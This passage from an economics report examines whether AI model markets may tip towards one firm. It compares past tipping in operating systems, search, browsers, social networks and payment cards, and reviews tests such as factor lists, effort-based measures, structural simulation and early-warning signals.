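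That explanation is plausible, but the figures would look the same if these customers stayed because the model still suited their work best. Some users of DeepSeek's models left and came back a few months later, apparently after trying alternatives, which is hard to attribute to switching costs. Many of the 60 percent who stopped using Claude 4 Sonnet may have moved to the next Claude model.

Responses to price cuts are another way to test how readily customers switch. Several hosts often rent out the same open-weight model, so customers can change hosts and keep their prompts, tests and know-how. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that cuts its price by 10 percent increases its usage by only slightly more than 10 percent, even after allowing for differences in speed. One might expect a much larger increase when the products are nearly identical. The estimate covers only the short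 run, and customers may trust some hosts more than others, but it suggests that many don't shop around even when moving is easy.

Such inertia didn't protect OpenAI's lead among American businesses from Anthropic's rise. Anthropic may have risen without many businesses switching, because a challenger in a fast-growing market can overtake the leader by winning most of the new customers.

### Defaults and bundles

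The Autorité considers agents harder to expand than to launch, in large part because developers need access to users. Google can preinstall Gemini on Android phones, which more than seven in ten French smartphone owners use. Microsoft can put Copilot into Word and Excel, and Meta can put its assistant into WhatsApp, from which it tried to exclude rivals.

The built-in assistant often works better too, because it can open documents, calendars and messages directly. Microsoft offers outside developers several ways to connect to its products, but companies told the Autorité that an outside agent may not get the same depth of access. A user may therefore sensibly prefer Copilot to an assistant that has a better model but can't open the user's spreadsheets.

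Bundling makes it even harder for rivals to win customers. Suppose a company already pays for office software that includes an assistant, and a rival assistant costs $20 a month per employee. The rival has to be worth at least $20 more than the included one, even if both cost the same to run. Employees benefit from having an assistant at no extra charge, so the bundle isn't harmful in itself. One company told the Autorité that it expects suppliers to separate the assistant from the software and charge a very high price for it once rivals have gone. The authority treats this as a future risk. The price increase would work only if customers couldn't easily leave by then, or if new rivals couldn't enter.

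Advertising could strengthen the advantage of a large audience through an indirect network effect. More users attract more advertisers, whose payments can fund a better free service, which attracts more users.

The main evidence against the power of defaults is the success of companies that had none. OpenAI reached the public first and drew people to its own website and app. Anthropic sold Claude through all three large clouds and connected it to programs businesses already used, such as Slack and Microsoft 365. ChatGPT kept its large lead in chatbot sessions despite Gemini's place on Android phones. But counts of chatbot sessions may miss people who use Gemini or Copilot inside another product. Defaults may also have more influence on people who start using AI later and care less about which assistant they get.

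A developer can offer its own assistant through Siri, Apple's voice assistant, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Elon Musk's xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in 2025, alleging that their agreement made ChatGPT the only outside assistant built into Apple's phones. According to the Autorité, that exclusivity has since come into question, and Apple planned to open Siri to other assistants with its autumn 2026 software.

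A developer can also supply the model behind Siri, and the Autorité names Google's Gemini among the outside models that Apple uses. In that role, Google earns a fee, but Apple keeps the relationship with the user and could replace Gemini without users doing anything. Such a deal would help Google lock in consumers only if it also gave Google something lasting, such as usage data or a long exclusive term.

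Agents also need access to other companies' services. Amazon has blocked shopping agents from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Perplexity from its store. Amazon says it must be able to monitor agents to protect customers' data and shopping experience, while Perplexity says Amazon is protecting its advertising revenue. In March 2026 an American court barred Perplexity's agent from shopping there, but the order is on hold during an appeal. If large stores admit only their own agents or those of chosen partners, an independent agent will be less useful however good its model is.

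### When the supplier is also a competitor

Many companies build applications on models from developers that sell competing applications. For example, a coding tool may run on Claude while Anthropic sells Claude Code. The model developer sells more tokens when the rival tool succeeds, but it may earn more if the tool's customers switch to its own product.

Suppose the developer earns $4 a month from each person who uses the rival tool and $20 from each customer of its own. If it slows down the rival's service and 100 people leave the tool, it loses $400 a month. If 30 of them move to its own product, it gains $600, so the slowdown is profitable. The slowdown loses money if fewer than 20 move, or if the tool's owner responds by switching its other 500 users to a different model, which would cost the developer another $2,000 a month.

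*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) formally models a supplier's trade-off in deciding whether to treat rivals worse than its own application. The supplier has more reason to do so when its own application is more profitable and when users care more about the quality of the underlying model. It has less reason when it earns more from selling access and when rivals would leave if the service got worse. Routing services therefore protect even applications that never switch, because the supplier knows they could.

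A supplier can disadvantage a rival without refusing to serve it. It can give its own application faster responses, support for longer documents or earlier access to new features. If it also runs the assistant through which people find applications, it can steer them to its own. It can also price its own application below what the rival pays for tokens. If a heavy user consumes $150 of tokens a month at list prices and the supplier sells its own coding agent for $100 a month, a rival that matches that price loses $50 a month on each such user.

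Besanson rates Google's and OpenAI's incentives to disadvantage rivals as the strongest, and Anthropic's as weak in consumer products but stronger in coding, where Claude Code competes with tools that use the same Anthropic models. These ratings depend partly on judgement, and Besanson's economic model assumes only one supplier, whereas applications can choose among at least three. The model shows when a supplier would have a motive to disadvantage rivals, but it isn't evidence that any supplier has done so.

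A model that only some customers may use is the hardest case to judge. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 generally but limited the more capable Mythos Preview to selected partners. Besanson argues that such a gap can harm excluded rivals for longer than slow service does, because competition among suppliers of ordinary models doesn't close it. But developers may have good safety reasons to restrict a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. To distinguish a safety restriction from one that shuts out rivals, an authority would need to know whether the developer's own commercial products use the restricted model, and whether a competitor that accepted the same safety conditions could use it.

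## What could be seen before earlier firms became dominant

Outsiders find it hard to tell when a firm's advantages have begun to sustain its lead. Dylan Minor, who helped run the laboratory experiments in which nearly every market tipped, told Kellogg Insight that in real markets "we just get a snapshot in time." According to the article, tipping may be obvious only after it has happened.

We have snapshots of many older markets and know how most of them turned out. From these we can learn what someone without access to company files could have measured, and how long before the leader's dominance was obvious.

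### PC operating systems

In 1981, IBM chose Microsoft's MS-DOS for its first personal computer, and MS-DOS became the main operating system for PCs with Intel-compatible chips. When the US government later took Microsoft to trial, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found in its 1999 *Findings of Fact* that Microsoft's share of this market had been above 90 percent in every year of the previous decade and had recently reached 95 percent. Someone watching only market share could have seen Microsoft's dominance by about 1990.

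The feedback loop depended on which operating systems software developers chose to support. Suppose a developer can sell a $50 program to one in every hundred users of any operating system. The program would bring in $50 million on a system with 100 million users and $1 million on one with 2 million. If adapting it to the smaller system costs $1.5 million, the developer won't do it. Users of the smaller system then have fewer programs, so fewer people buy it.

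Developers' choices can give an earlier warning than sales, because developers must guess how many users a system will have when their program is ready. For example, IBM launched OS/2 Warp in late 1994 to compete with Windows and spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract developers before giving up in 1996. At its peak, OS/2 had 10 percent of the market but ran only about 2,500 programs, while Windows supported more than 70,000 by the time of Microsoft's antitrust trial. These figures come from different years, but the gap suggests that developers had much less faith in OS/2 than its market share implied.

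A count of new programs can also overstate a new operating system's chances of challenging Windows. The court noted that some developers like a new system because they can be the first to sell, say, a spreadsheet for it. Once each major category has a product, this incentive disappears and growth may stall, even after a promising first year.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, challenged the court's reliance on the 70,000 programs. The number probably exaggerates what a rival needed, since most people use only a few dozen. But Apple's Mac OS had more than 12,000 programs and still wasn't a realistic substitute for most Windows users, although Apple's higher prices were also a reason.

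Evidence from prices came much later. In November 1997, Microsoft studied what to charge for an upgrade to Windows 98. It considered $49 but chose $89, which it found would bring in the most revenue. It didn't consider rivals' prices when it set the price of Windows 98. It also raised the price of Windows 95 for most PC makers just before Windows 98 came out, when a firm facing competition would normally have held or cut it. This is good evidence of market power, but outsiders could not have seen Microsoft's reasoning without its internal documents.

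The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating Microsoft fairly early, in 1990. In 1994 the Justice Department settled with the company over licences that charged PC makers for every machine they shipped, with or without Microsoft's software. The lawsuit that established Microsoft's monopoly power came in 1998, about eight years after its share had passed 90 percent.

### Web search

Google was founded in 1998 and ranked web pages partly by how many other pages linked to them, which gave better results than earlier search engines. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority reports that Google was already the largest search engine by 2000, and that it grew rapidly after Yahoo, then one of the largest internet portals, made it the default. By 2009 it handled more than 90 percent of searches worldwide. Precise figures are hard to find for the years before 2009, when the market probably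 tipped.

Judge Amit Mehta's *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2024) put Google's share of American queries at 80 percent in 2009 and nearly 90 percent in 2020. Microsoft's Bing was second with about 6 percent. Google's share rose by less than one percentage point a year, and the increase only confirmed a lead that was already secure.

The Danish authority thinks the main cause was the data feedback loop, especially for rare queries. Allcott and colleagues estimate that Google's click data would win Bing hardly any users, which casts doubt on this explanation. The authority also gives weight to the advertising revenue that a larger audience brings. It concludes that search has tipped mainly because nothing had seriously disturbed Google's position for at least 15 years, and this conclusion doesn't depend on which loop was stronger.

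Google also paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers a share of its advertising revenue to make it the default and not preload another general search engine. The payments came to more than $26 billion in 2021, nearly four times all of Google's other search-specific costs and about 18 percent of the $146 billion it earned from advertising. According to the legal news site JD Supra, Judge Mehta found that the contracts closed off half of the market for general search.

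Even an outsider who knew about these contracts would have struggled to interpret them. The contracts did little to keep rivals out if people would have chosen Google anyway, but if they wouldn't have, Google was more vulnerable than its market share suggested. Mehta accepted that Google had the best search engine, but he found that many users stay with the default. When Google later had to show Android users in Europe a menu of search engines, its share didn't noticeably change. By then, many people may have preferred Google or never tried anything else.

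Mehta also held that the contracts deprived rivals of scale and gave them less reason to invest and innovate. Outsiders can rarely observe this loss of incentive, because a company that decides not to enter a market has no sales or spending to report. The Danish authority cites an internal Google estimate of what a search engine would cost Apple. Even if Apple's engineering and product management costs were only a third of Google's, it would have to spend $7 billion a year, more than 40 percent of its 2019 research and development budget.

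People pay nothing to search, so any price increase had to fall on advertisers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* excerpts the ruling, which found that Google had profitably raised prices well above the competitive level. Google's text advertisements had also become worse for advertisers, because Google gave them less information in its reports on search queries and no longer let them opt out of keyword matching.

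The European Commission opened its first formal investigation of Google's search business in November 2010. The Justice Department didn't sue until October 2020, and Judge Mehta ruled on liability in August 2024, leaving remedies for later. The usual method of proving monopoly power makes an early ruling less likely. Plaintiffs commonly show that a firm has a dominant market share protected by barriers to entry, as the Congressional Research Service's *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search* explains, but a firm that is about to become dominant doesn't have that share yet.

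### Browsers

Netscape released its Navigator browser in December 1994, and by January 1996 Navigator accounted for more than 80 percent of browser use. At that point, it would have been reasonable to predict that Netscape would dominate browsers.

Microsoft had released Internet Explorer in July 1995. It gave the browser away, while Netscape charged about $50, and made it the default on Windows. The Microsoft trial produced unusually detailed figures on what happened next:

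| Measure | Navigator | Internet Explorer |
|---|---|---|
| All browser use, January 1996 | above 80% | about 5% |
| All browser use, November 1997 | 55% | 36% |
| New users, second half of 1997 | 39% | 57% |
| All browser use, late summer 1998 | about 50% | about 50% |

The earliest clear warning was in the figures for new users. In late 1997, Navigator was still well ahead in total use, but Internet Explorer was already winning most new users. If that continued, Internet Explorer would eventually take the lead.

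New users' choices indicated the direction of the change in market share better than its speed. Suppose the number of users grows by half each year, 57 percent of newcomers choose Internet Explorer, and no existing users switch. Internet Explorer's share would then rise from 36 percent to 43 percent after one year and 51 percent after three. It actually reached about 50 percent in less than a year, probably in part because existing users changed browser when they replaced their PCs.

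Microsoft underestimated how far the market would tip. In February 1998, its best model predicted that Internet Explorer would have between 60 and 68 percent of use in early 2001. According to the Danish authority's sources, Internet Explorer's share was between 80 and 95 percent from 2000 to 2004. A forecast that assumes the leader will keep attracting the same share of new users will be too low if a growing lead makes new users more likely to choose the leader.

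Outsiders also faced conflicting figures. The advertising company AdKnowledge counted which browsers people used to view its clients' advertisements, and its data showed Navigator's share falling from 75 percent to 56 percent between the first and third quarters of 1997. A survey that Microsoft had commissioned showed Navigator steady at about 55 percent over the same period. The District Court later rejected the survey because many people had misunderstood the questions, but an official in 1997 could have been unsure whether Navigator was losing share.

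Netscape's growth was also misleading. The estimated number of Americans using Navigator rose from 15 million in 1996 to 33 million in December 1998, but Netscape lost market share because the market grew even faster.

Microsoft's contracts were another early sign. The company restricted how PC makers could promote Navigator and gave internet providers benefits for favouring Internet Explorer. In August 1997, after Microsoft had threatened to stop making Office for the Mac, Apple agreed to make Internet Explorer the default browser on its computers. The court found that ordinary users had seen little difference in quality between the two browsers since late 1996, so a better product couldn't explain most of the shift to Internet Explorer. By the time Netscape agreed to a takeover in November 1998, it had lost much of the revenue it needed to improve Navigator.

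In 2004, Internet Explorer had 95 percent of the browser market and looked as secure as Google does in search. But Microsoft released only one update between 2001 and 2006. Mozilla launched Firefox in 2004 and Google launched Chrome in 2008, and Chrome overtook Internet Explorer in 2012. People could switch easily because most websites worked in any browser and the new browsers were free.

The Danish authority also says antitrust enforcement was central to reopening the market, but the timing only partly supports this. A 2001 settlement in the United States required Microsoft to give other software makers better access to Windows, which could have helped Firefox. But the European Commission decision that led Microsoft to offer Windows users a choice of browsers came in December 2009, about five years after Internet Explorer's share began to fall. The choice screen still had an effect. People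 viewed it 795 million times and installed 165 million browsers, about one for every five views.

In 2025, Chrome accounted for 66 percent of browser use worldwide and Apple's Safari for 17 percent. The Danish authority concludes that the market has tipped into a stable duopoly, though it is less confident in this conclusion than in its conclusion about search because the duopoly is only about five years old. "Stable" may be too strong, since two earlier leaders each held a share of more than 80 percent and then lost it. The authority's best argument is that Chrome and Safari now depend on Android and Apple devices, which people replace much less readily than browsers.

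### Social networks

MySpace launched in 2003 and was the most visited website in the United States by about 2007, ahead of the leading search engines. Facebook overtook it in number of users in 2008, although a simple theory would have predicted that the strong direct network effects of social networks would preserve MySpace's lead. A cleaner design and better technology helped Facebook, while MySpace's pages had so many advertisements that users found them unpleasant.

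The British competition authority later doubted whether the market had ever fully tipped to MySpace, because MySpace led for only a couple of years while the market was young and growing fast. That doubt is reasonable, but it would have been hard to act on in 2007, because nobody knew then how long the lead would last.

In 2011, Google launched Google+, a well-funded rival network with a product much like Facebook's. It closed the network in 2019. Observers would have taken this failure as strong evidence that even a well-funded competitor could no longer enter the market.

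TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018, and by early 2025 more than 170 million Americans used it every month. It mostly showed short videos chosen by an algorithm, so newcomers could enjoy it without persuading their friends to join. Network effects had protected Facebook much better against a company that copied it than against one that offered something different. The court in the Microsoft case had described a similar pattern in software, where a leader often loses its position to a new technology that makes the leader's product category less important.

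The best early clue was that people used several networks at once. The Danish authority cites an estimate that the average social media user visits 6.8 platforms a month. It also cites a British finding that 90 percent of Snapchat's audience and 86 percent of TikTok's also visited Facebook. But the British figures show only that users of smaller networks also used the largest one. To judge whether the smaller networks put pressure on Facebook, an authority would need to know how many Facebook users visited them.

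The Danish authority concludes that the market hasn't tipped, despite strong network effects, because the platforms serve different purposes and people can easily use several. It adds that a narrower definition of the market might have changed this conclusion.

In October 2014, the European Commission cleared Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp after noting that people often use several messaging apps. In December 2020, the FTC sued the company, now called Meta, alleging that it had protected a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC defined a market for "personal social networking" that included Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small network called MeWe, but not TikTok or YouTube.

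Meta won the FTC's antitrust case over Instagram and WhatsApp. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta holds no monopoly, because TikTok and YouTube belong in the same market. Only 17 percent of the time Americans now spend on Facebook, and 7 percent of their time on Instagram, goes to posts from friends. They spend most of the rest watching videos from strangers, much as they do on TikTok. Boasberg also considered what people did when an app suddenly became unavailable, as when India banned TikTok and when Meta's apps failed in 2021. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* reports that he concluded people treat TikTok and YouTube as alternatives to Meta's apps. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

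The ruling doesn't settle whether Meta had a monopoly earlier. As the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out, the FTC had to prove that Meta has one now, whatever power it had when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp. In *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025), the law firm Skadden advises companies in fast-moving markets to gather evidence that past market shares don't predict future competition. Skadden was advising potential defendants, but the history of MySpace supports its point.

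Authorities can also disagree about the same company at nearly the same time. In November 2024, a year before Boasberg's ruling, the European Commission found Meta dominant in personal social networks. According to the Danish authority, the Commission defined that market to include TikTok but not YouTube, so it found Meta dominant even with TikTok counted as a rival.

### Markets with several platforms

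Payment cards have strong network effects because shops want to accept the cards that people carry, and people want cards that shops accept. Yet Americans have had a choice of Visa, MasterCard, American Express and others for decades. In 1999, Visa handled about 47 percent of American spending on credit and charge cards, MasterCard 26 percent, American Express 20 percent and Discover 6 percent, according to the federal appeals court in *United States v. Visa*. The market has stayed divided partly because a second card takes up little room in a wallet and a shop can accept several kinds with one machine.

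Two signs of a tipped market were nevertheless present. Visa and MasterCard barred their member banks from issuing American Express or Discover cards. The Justice Department sued them in 1998, and the trial court found in 2001 that they had also raised merchant fees several times without losing a single merchant. These signs were good evidence that both networks had market power, but it would have been wrong to conclude that one network would soon have the whole market.

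A market that firms share equally can still change. In 2012, Kellogg Insight said that BlackBerry, the iPhone and Android coexisted in the smartphone market, and reported that CareerBuilder, Yahoo and Monster had divided job advertisements almost equally. BlackBerry has since stopped making phones, and newer job sites have overtaken all three older ones.

The Danish market for used-car websites shows how misleading it can be to measure only one side of a platform. Bilbasen opened in 2000 and Biltorvet a year later. In 2013, Biltorvet had more car advertisements than Bilbasen but attracted far fewer buyers, so counting only advertisements would have made the two look like close competitors. Dealers could easily advertise on both sites, but the available data suggest that most buyers looked at only one.

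Peugeot dealers later boycotted Bilbasen and argued that the market had tipped. In 2022, the Danish Competition Council ruled that the boycott was illegal whether or not the dealers were right, so it never decided whether the market had tipped.

### Which signs came early

The table compares six possible signs. "Early" means an outsider could have noticed the sign before the leader's dominance was obvious, and "late" means the sign only confirmed the outcome.

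| Sign | PC operating systems | Search | Browsers, 1996–2004 | Social networks | Payment cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in share | Late in the court's figures, which start above 90% | Early: largest by 2000, though data are poor | Early: led among new users by late 1997 | Misleading: MySpace led, then lost | Several networks kept large shares |
| Loss of multi-homing | No clear change: few ever used two systems | No clear change: most used one engine | No clear change: most used the default | Absent | Absent |
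| Developers choosing one platform first | Early sign of OS/2's failure, but Microsoft already led | Not relevant | Partial: most still supported both in 1999 | No clear evidence | Absent: shops accept several cards |
| Rivals cutting investment | Late: IBM in 1996 | Late: court finding in 2024 | Late: Netscape by 1998 | Misleading: Google left, but TikTok grew | No clear evidence |
| Exclusive contracts | Licence terms, settled in 1994 | Early default deal with Yahoo; full extent known late | Early: before Internet Explorer led | Acquisitions instead | Present, but no single winner |
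| Price rises without loss of users | Late: 1998 | Late: advertisers paid more | Absent: browsers became free | Users pay nothing | Present, but no single winner |

New users' choices and exclusive contracts gave the most useful early warnings. Both influence where the market is going, while total share mostly reflects choices made years ago. But the evidence on new users' choices comes from only one market, and exclusive contracts are hard to interpret because a firm may sign them either when it is winning or when it fears losing.

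Price increases came late, which fits Klemperer's pattern of early bargains. Rivals usually cut investment late as well, after failing to win enough customers. Both signs can help prove a case in court, but an authority that waits for them has probably missed its chance to prevent tipping.

Multi-homing, or using several competing products, did not visibly decline in any of these markets shortly before one firm won. People used one operating system or search engine at a time from early on, and they still use several social networks and payment cards. Multi-homing therefore helped to show which markets were likely to tip, but not when. Even for identifying those markets, it wasn't decisive, because most people also used a single browser and that market reopened.

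An authority also cannot simply count the signs. The Danish authority lists eleven factors that contribute to tipping, but says that no particular number of them is enough and warns against counting one cause twice. For example, if people use a single product because switching is difficult, single-homing and high switching costs are partly the same evidence.

### The false alarms nobody remembers

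These histories probably make the signs look more reliable than they are. Economists and courts study Microsoft and Google because those companies became dominant. Few people study a company that grew quickly, signed exclusive contracts and then faded.

Suppose that 100 markets each have a fast-growing leader, and ten of them later tip. A certain sign appears in nine of those ten, but also in 30 of the 90 that stay open. Someone who studies only the ten that tipped will find the sign in 90 percent of them. But only nine of the 39 markets with the sign tip, so an official who sees it in a new market should put the chance of tipping at about 23 percent.

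People remember the false alarms about Netscape in early 1996 and MySpace in 2007 mainly because the companies that beat them became famous. There must be many other false alarms in markets that no court or historian has examined.

Lawsuits also affect which evidence becomes public. Much of what is known about new browser users and the price of Windows comes from documents Microsoft had to produce for its trial. Comparable records from markets without such lawsuits mostly remain private, so researchers can't check how often the same signs appeared there.

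If an authority bans an exclusive contract and the market stays open, an earlier warning of lock-in looks like a false alarm even if it was correct. Browsers may be a partial example, since nobody knows how Firefox would have done without the 2001 Microsoft settlement.

The Danish authority reduced the selection problem by including social networks, which it thinks haven't tipped. But its case studies are a handful of well-known digital markets, and it knew how most of them had turned out. A fairer test would be to choose a past date, list every market where a given sign was visible then, and count how many tipped.

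## Tests for a market that is about to tip

Economists have proposed several ways to tell whether a market is about to tip, but nobody seems to have tried any of them on a complete list of past markets. One method, a list of risk factors, can show which markets are prone to tip before any firm has pulled ahead. Another, studying how hard the leader works to win customers, can show that a market has probably just tipped.

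### Lists of risk factors

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority uses a three-step method to assess whether a market is tipping. Its officials judge how strongly each of eleven factors is present, look for any other factors specific to the market, and consider how all of these affect one another. They then conclude that the market has tipped, is likely to tip or is unlikely to tip. They need evidence on users' habits, costs and technology, but the method involves no calculation.

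The table lists the eleven factors and summarises what the authority found in two markets.

| Factor | Browsers (tipped to two firms) | Social networks (not tipped) |
|---|---|---|
| Network effects | Mostly indirect, and not the main cause | Strong |
| Switching barriers | Free to switch, but habits are strong | Low |
| Single-homing | Common | Rare |
| Data advantages | Minor | Large |
| Economies of scale | Important for growth | Helpful but not essential |
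| Ecosystem of linked products | Important | Limited effect |
| Advantage of being first | Weak | Weak |
| Free services | Yes | Yes |
| Similar products and tastes | Yes | No |
| Low interoperability | No | Yes |
| Little disruptive innovation | No | No |

Browsers have about six of the factors and social networks about four, which fits the authority's conclusions. But the authority calls strong network effects essential to tipping, and of the two markets, it found them only in social networks, which hadn't tipped.

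Counting factors proves little because the same factor can work in opposite directions. The authority thinks tipping was more likely with free browsers, since rivals couldn't compete on price, but less likely with free social networks, since people could join several at no cost. Switching costs alone can shrink a large firm's share through Klemperer's "fat-cat" effect, but combined with network effects they make its lead last longer.

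A count of warning signs can also include the same cause more than once. For example, an AI assistant's lack of an export button could count as evidence of low interoperability, high switching barriers and single-homing.

Bedre-Defolie and Nitsche (2020), in *When Do Markets Tip?*, offer a shorter guide for markets with platforms that bring different groups of users together. According to ESMT Berlin, they ask four questions:

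- Does anything make a platform less valuable as it grows?
- Does anything help smaller platforms gain users?
- Does anything make smaller platforms attractive to at least some users?
- Does any platform benefit from its position in another market?

For coding agents, the answers would be mixed. A popular agent may slow down when too many people use it at once, and shared protocols help small suppliers connect to the same tools as large ones. But some suppliers own the software programmers work in. The guide has no rule for weighing three encouraging answers against one worrying one.

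Bedre-Defolie and Nitsche also ask whether the platform's main service is free, which matters because a rival can't undercut a price of zero. They think tipping is more likely in search and social media, which are free to users, than in job matching or dating, where at least one side has to pay.

Similar lists can lead to different conclusions about the same industry. ESMT Berlin's summary describes many social media markets as having tipped to Facebook, but the Danish authority thinks social networks haven't tipped. Part of the difference may come from how each defined the market, and neither list can show which definition is right.

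Frontier Economics, a consultancy that advises on competition cases, gives a simpler counterexample in *Tipping in digital markets*. Price comparison websites often have lock-in, economies of scale, several groups of users and network effects, but several sites usually compete. The consultancy attributes this to the sites differing in ways that appeal to different people, who therefore use more than one. It adds that differences in quality push a market towards tipping when all the products are free and everyone agrees which is best, because everyone then chooses the same one.

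Officials can use factor lists to spot risks before any firm leads, but not to predict when a market will tip or which firm will win. When the Danish authority applied its list to AI models in 2025, it could conclude only that there were risks of unclear size. More usefully, it named developments to watch, including whether one or a few models become the default for most AI applications, whether developers choose a model because other developers use it, and whether large AI companies get scarce chips before small ones do.

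### Growth without effort

Nicolas Petit wants authorities to concentrate on markets that have already tipped. In a 2021 article for ProMarket, a website on competition policy, he and Natalia Moreno Belloso proposed a way to identify them. Their test is whether a firm keeps gaining users after it has sharply reduced its efforts to attract them. They reason that the leader has to work for its growth only until the market tips.

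The test needs data from only one firm. An authority would need the product's user numbers, its prices, and the firm's spending on advertising, on recruiting customers and on content meant to attract them. Companies rarely publish such figures for a single product, so the authority would have to demand them. It would then look for a sudden drop in that spending, or a jump in price, while user numbers kept growing. Petit and Moreno Belloso don't specify how large the change must be.

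Some of Petit and Moreno Belloso's examples are of firms that raised prices or cut back free offers. AOL, an early internet provider, raised its subscription price in 1998 and still gained subscribers. Adobe cut the free trial of its design software from 30 days to seven in 2016, and Google announced that it would end unlimited free storage for photos. Petit and Moreno Belloso don't treat such changes as proof of tipping, because firms also raise prices to recover past investments. A test based on price alone would classify too many markets as tipped.

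They have more confidence in spending as a test. Spotify was paying millions for exclusive podcasts by celebrities such as Joe Rogan, which suggested to them that podcast distribution hadn't tipped. Hiring can be informative too. If Apple's App Store team mainly hires app reviewers rather than marketers, Apple may be maintaining demand rather than trying to increase it.

Suppose an AI developer spends $300 million in one year on advertising, discounts and free use, and gains 30 million users at $10 each. The next year it spends $120 million and gains 40 million users at $3 each. By this test, the market may well have tipped. But if a smaller rival's cost per new user also fell from $10 to $3, the more likely explanation is that more people wanted AI assistants. The test is convenient because it needs only one firm's data, but an authority that studied only the leader would miss this explanation.

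AOL illustrates the same problem. Its subscriber numbers grew during an internet boom, but it began losing customers a few years later as people moved from dial-up to broadband. Even if the market had tipped to AOL, its lead didn't last long.

Google Search is a harder case for the test. Petit and Moreno Belloso cite its rapid success as an example of tipping, but they also count Google's payments for traffic as effort to expand demand. Google paid more than $26 billion for default placement in 2021, so by this measure search hadn't tipped. The payments could instead be seen as mainly a way to keep rivals away from users, but an authority would then have to decide the purpose of each expense, and the test would no longer be simple.

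The test gives little warning, because the leader can relax only once its growth sustains itself. It could still detect tipping years before a firm reaches the market share that courts usually look for.

### Comparing the market with one that didn't tip

In *Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects* (2010), Jean-Pierre Dubé, Günter Hitsch and Pradeep Chintagunta measure tipping as the extra concentration that indirect network effects cause. They apply this measure to the 1990s contest between two incompatible game consoles, Sony's PlayStation and the Nintendo 64.

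In their model, buyers decide each month whether to buy a console now or wait, and they try to predict future prices and games. Console makers set prices with future sales in mind, and software companies release more games for a console that more people own. The researchers estimated buyers' preferences from monthly data on sales, prices and the number of games, and added industry figures on production costs and royalties. They then calculated:

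tipping = C(full) − C(weak)

where C is the expected share of the larger console among all consoles sold in the first 25 months. C(full) uses the estimated strength of the network effect, and C(weak) uses a lower strength.

A 2008 draft paper simulated competition between Sony's and Nintendo's game consoles, with the value that buyers place on a variety of games set to a quarter, a half and three-quarters of its estimated level. At all three levels, Nintendo's console, which cost $122 to make compared with $147 for Sony's, led in all 5,000 simulations, but its expected share stayed between 55 and 59 percent. At the full estimate, the leading console's expected share rose to 83 percent, and Sony led in 84 percent of the simulations. Indirect network effects therefore raised concentration by at least 23 percentage points and changed the likely winner.

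Sony won in the model because it had more games. It charged software companies half the royalties that Nintendo did, and by June 1997 the PlayStation had 285 titles while the Nintendo 64 had 17, according to Chicago Booth. The sudden jump in concentration also matches the threshold in the earlier worked example. Weakening the network effect by a quarter would have kept the simulated market open, and an authority needs this kind of result to design a remedy.

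The result depends heavily on how patient buyers are. The researchers assumed, rather than estimated, that buyers value a benefit one month away at 90 percent of the same benefit today. If buyers value it at only 80 percent, the larger console's expected share stays near 59 percent and the market doesn't tip. This held when the researchers re-estimated buyers' other preferences using the 80 percent figure. They also caution against using the model to explain what actually happened, because it leaves out falling production costs and lasting differences in buyers' tastes.

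An authority could in principle use this method to see tipping in advance, by estimating buyers' preferences from a market's first year and simulating the next two. But AI would need a new economic model, because people keep a console for years, while a company can rent three AI models at once and drop one next month. By the time economists had built and checked it, the products it covered would probably be out of date.

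### Slow recovery from shocks

Ecologists and climate scientists look for thresholds using a method that needs much less data. *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) explains that a system close to a threshold recovers more slowly from small disturbances. A lake about to turn from clear to murky, for example, may take longer to clear after each storm.

The worked example of tipping behaves in the same way. Near an even split between two equally good products, a lead of x this month becomes tanh(b·x/2) next month, which is roughly (b/2)·x. If a free trial or a service failure gives one firm a small temporary lead, a fraction (b/2)ⁿ of it remains after n months, so the lead halves in ln(½) / ln(b/2) months.

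| Network effect (b) | Lead left after one month | Months until the lead halves | Typical size of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 1.0 | 1.2 points |
| 1.5 | 75% | 2.4 | 1.5 points |
| 1.8 | 90% | 6.6 | 2.3 points |
| 1.9 | 95% | 13.5 | 3.2 points |

The last column assumes that random events shift the lead by about one percentage point each month. As b approaches 2, the value at which an even split becomes unstable, leads last longer and market shares swing more widely. An authority could look for both changes using only monthly market shares, and could in theory detect them before either firm had a lasting lead.

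Researchers have tried the method on financial crises, with mixed results. The closest application to market shares may be a study of British car advertisements by Chris Boulton, Joshua Buxton and Timothy Lenton. The share of views going to electric cars jumped when fuel prices rose, and later jumps took longer to fade than earlier ones. But that study compared two technologies, and there seems to be no published test on the market shares of rival firms.

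The method works only if the network effect strengthens gradually. If b is already 3 when the products launch, the market tips without passing slowly through the values in the table.

Data series for AI products are also very short, and in short series the standard estimate of how much of a lead carries over from month to month tends to be too low. If the true figure is 90 percent, the estimate from 24 monthly figures averages about 75 percent. An official relying on that average would think that leads halve in 2.4 months rather than 6.6. Daily figures would add observations, but they would still cover only two years of competition.

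New models make recoveries even harder to observe. If leads take 6.6 months to halve and a developer releases a new model every three months, the next shock arrives before the market has recovered from the last one. A better model also changes the market shares that firms are heading towards, so a lead that persists may reflect a better product.

Customers' habits can produce the same signal without any network effect. If only a tenth of customers reconsider their supplier each month, 90 percent of any lead remains after a month even if b is zero. An authority could partly avoid this problem by looking only at new customers, who have no supplier yet.

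A fast recovery can also mean that the market has already firmly tipped. In the worked example with b = 3, the market settles at 93 to 7, and only about 40 percent of a small disturbance remains after a month. This is a faster recovery than in an open market with b = 1. If recovery slows in a tipped market, the leader may be about to lose its position.

Looking only at past collapses can make this method seem better than it is, and the same is true of the historical signs of tipping. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated populations that could collapse by chance without approaching a threshold. When they selected only the populations that had collapsed, they often found the supposed warning signals anyway.

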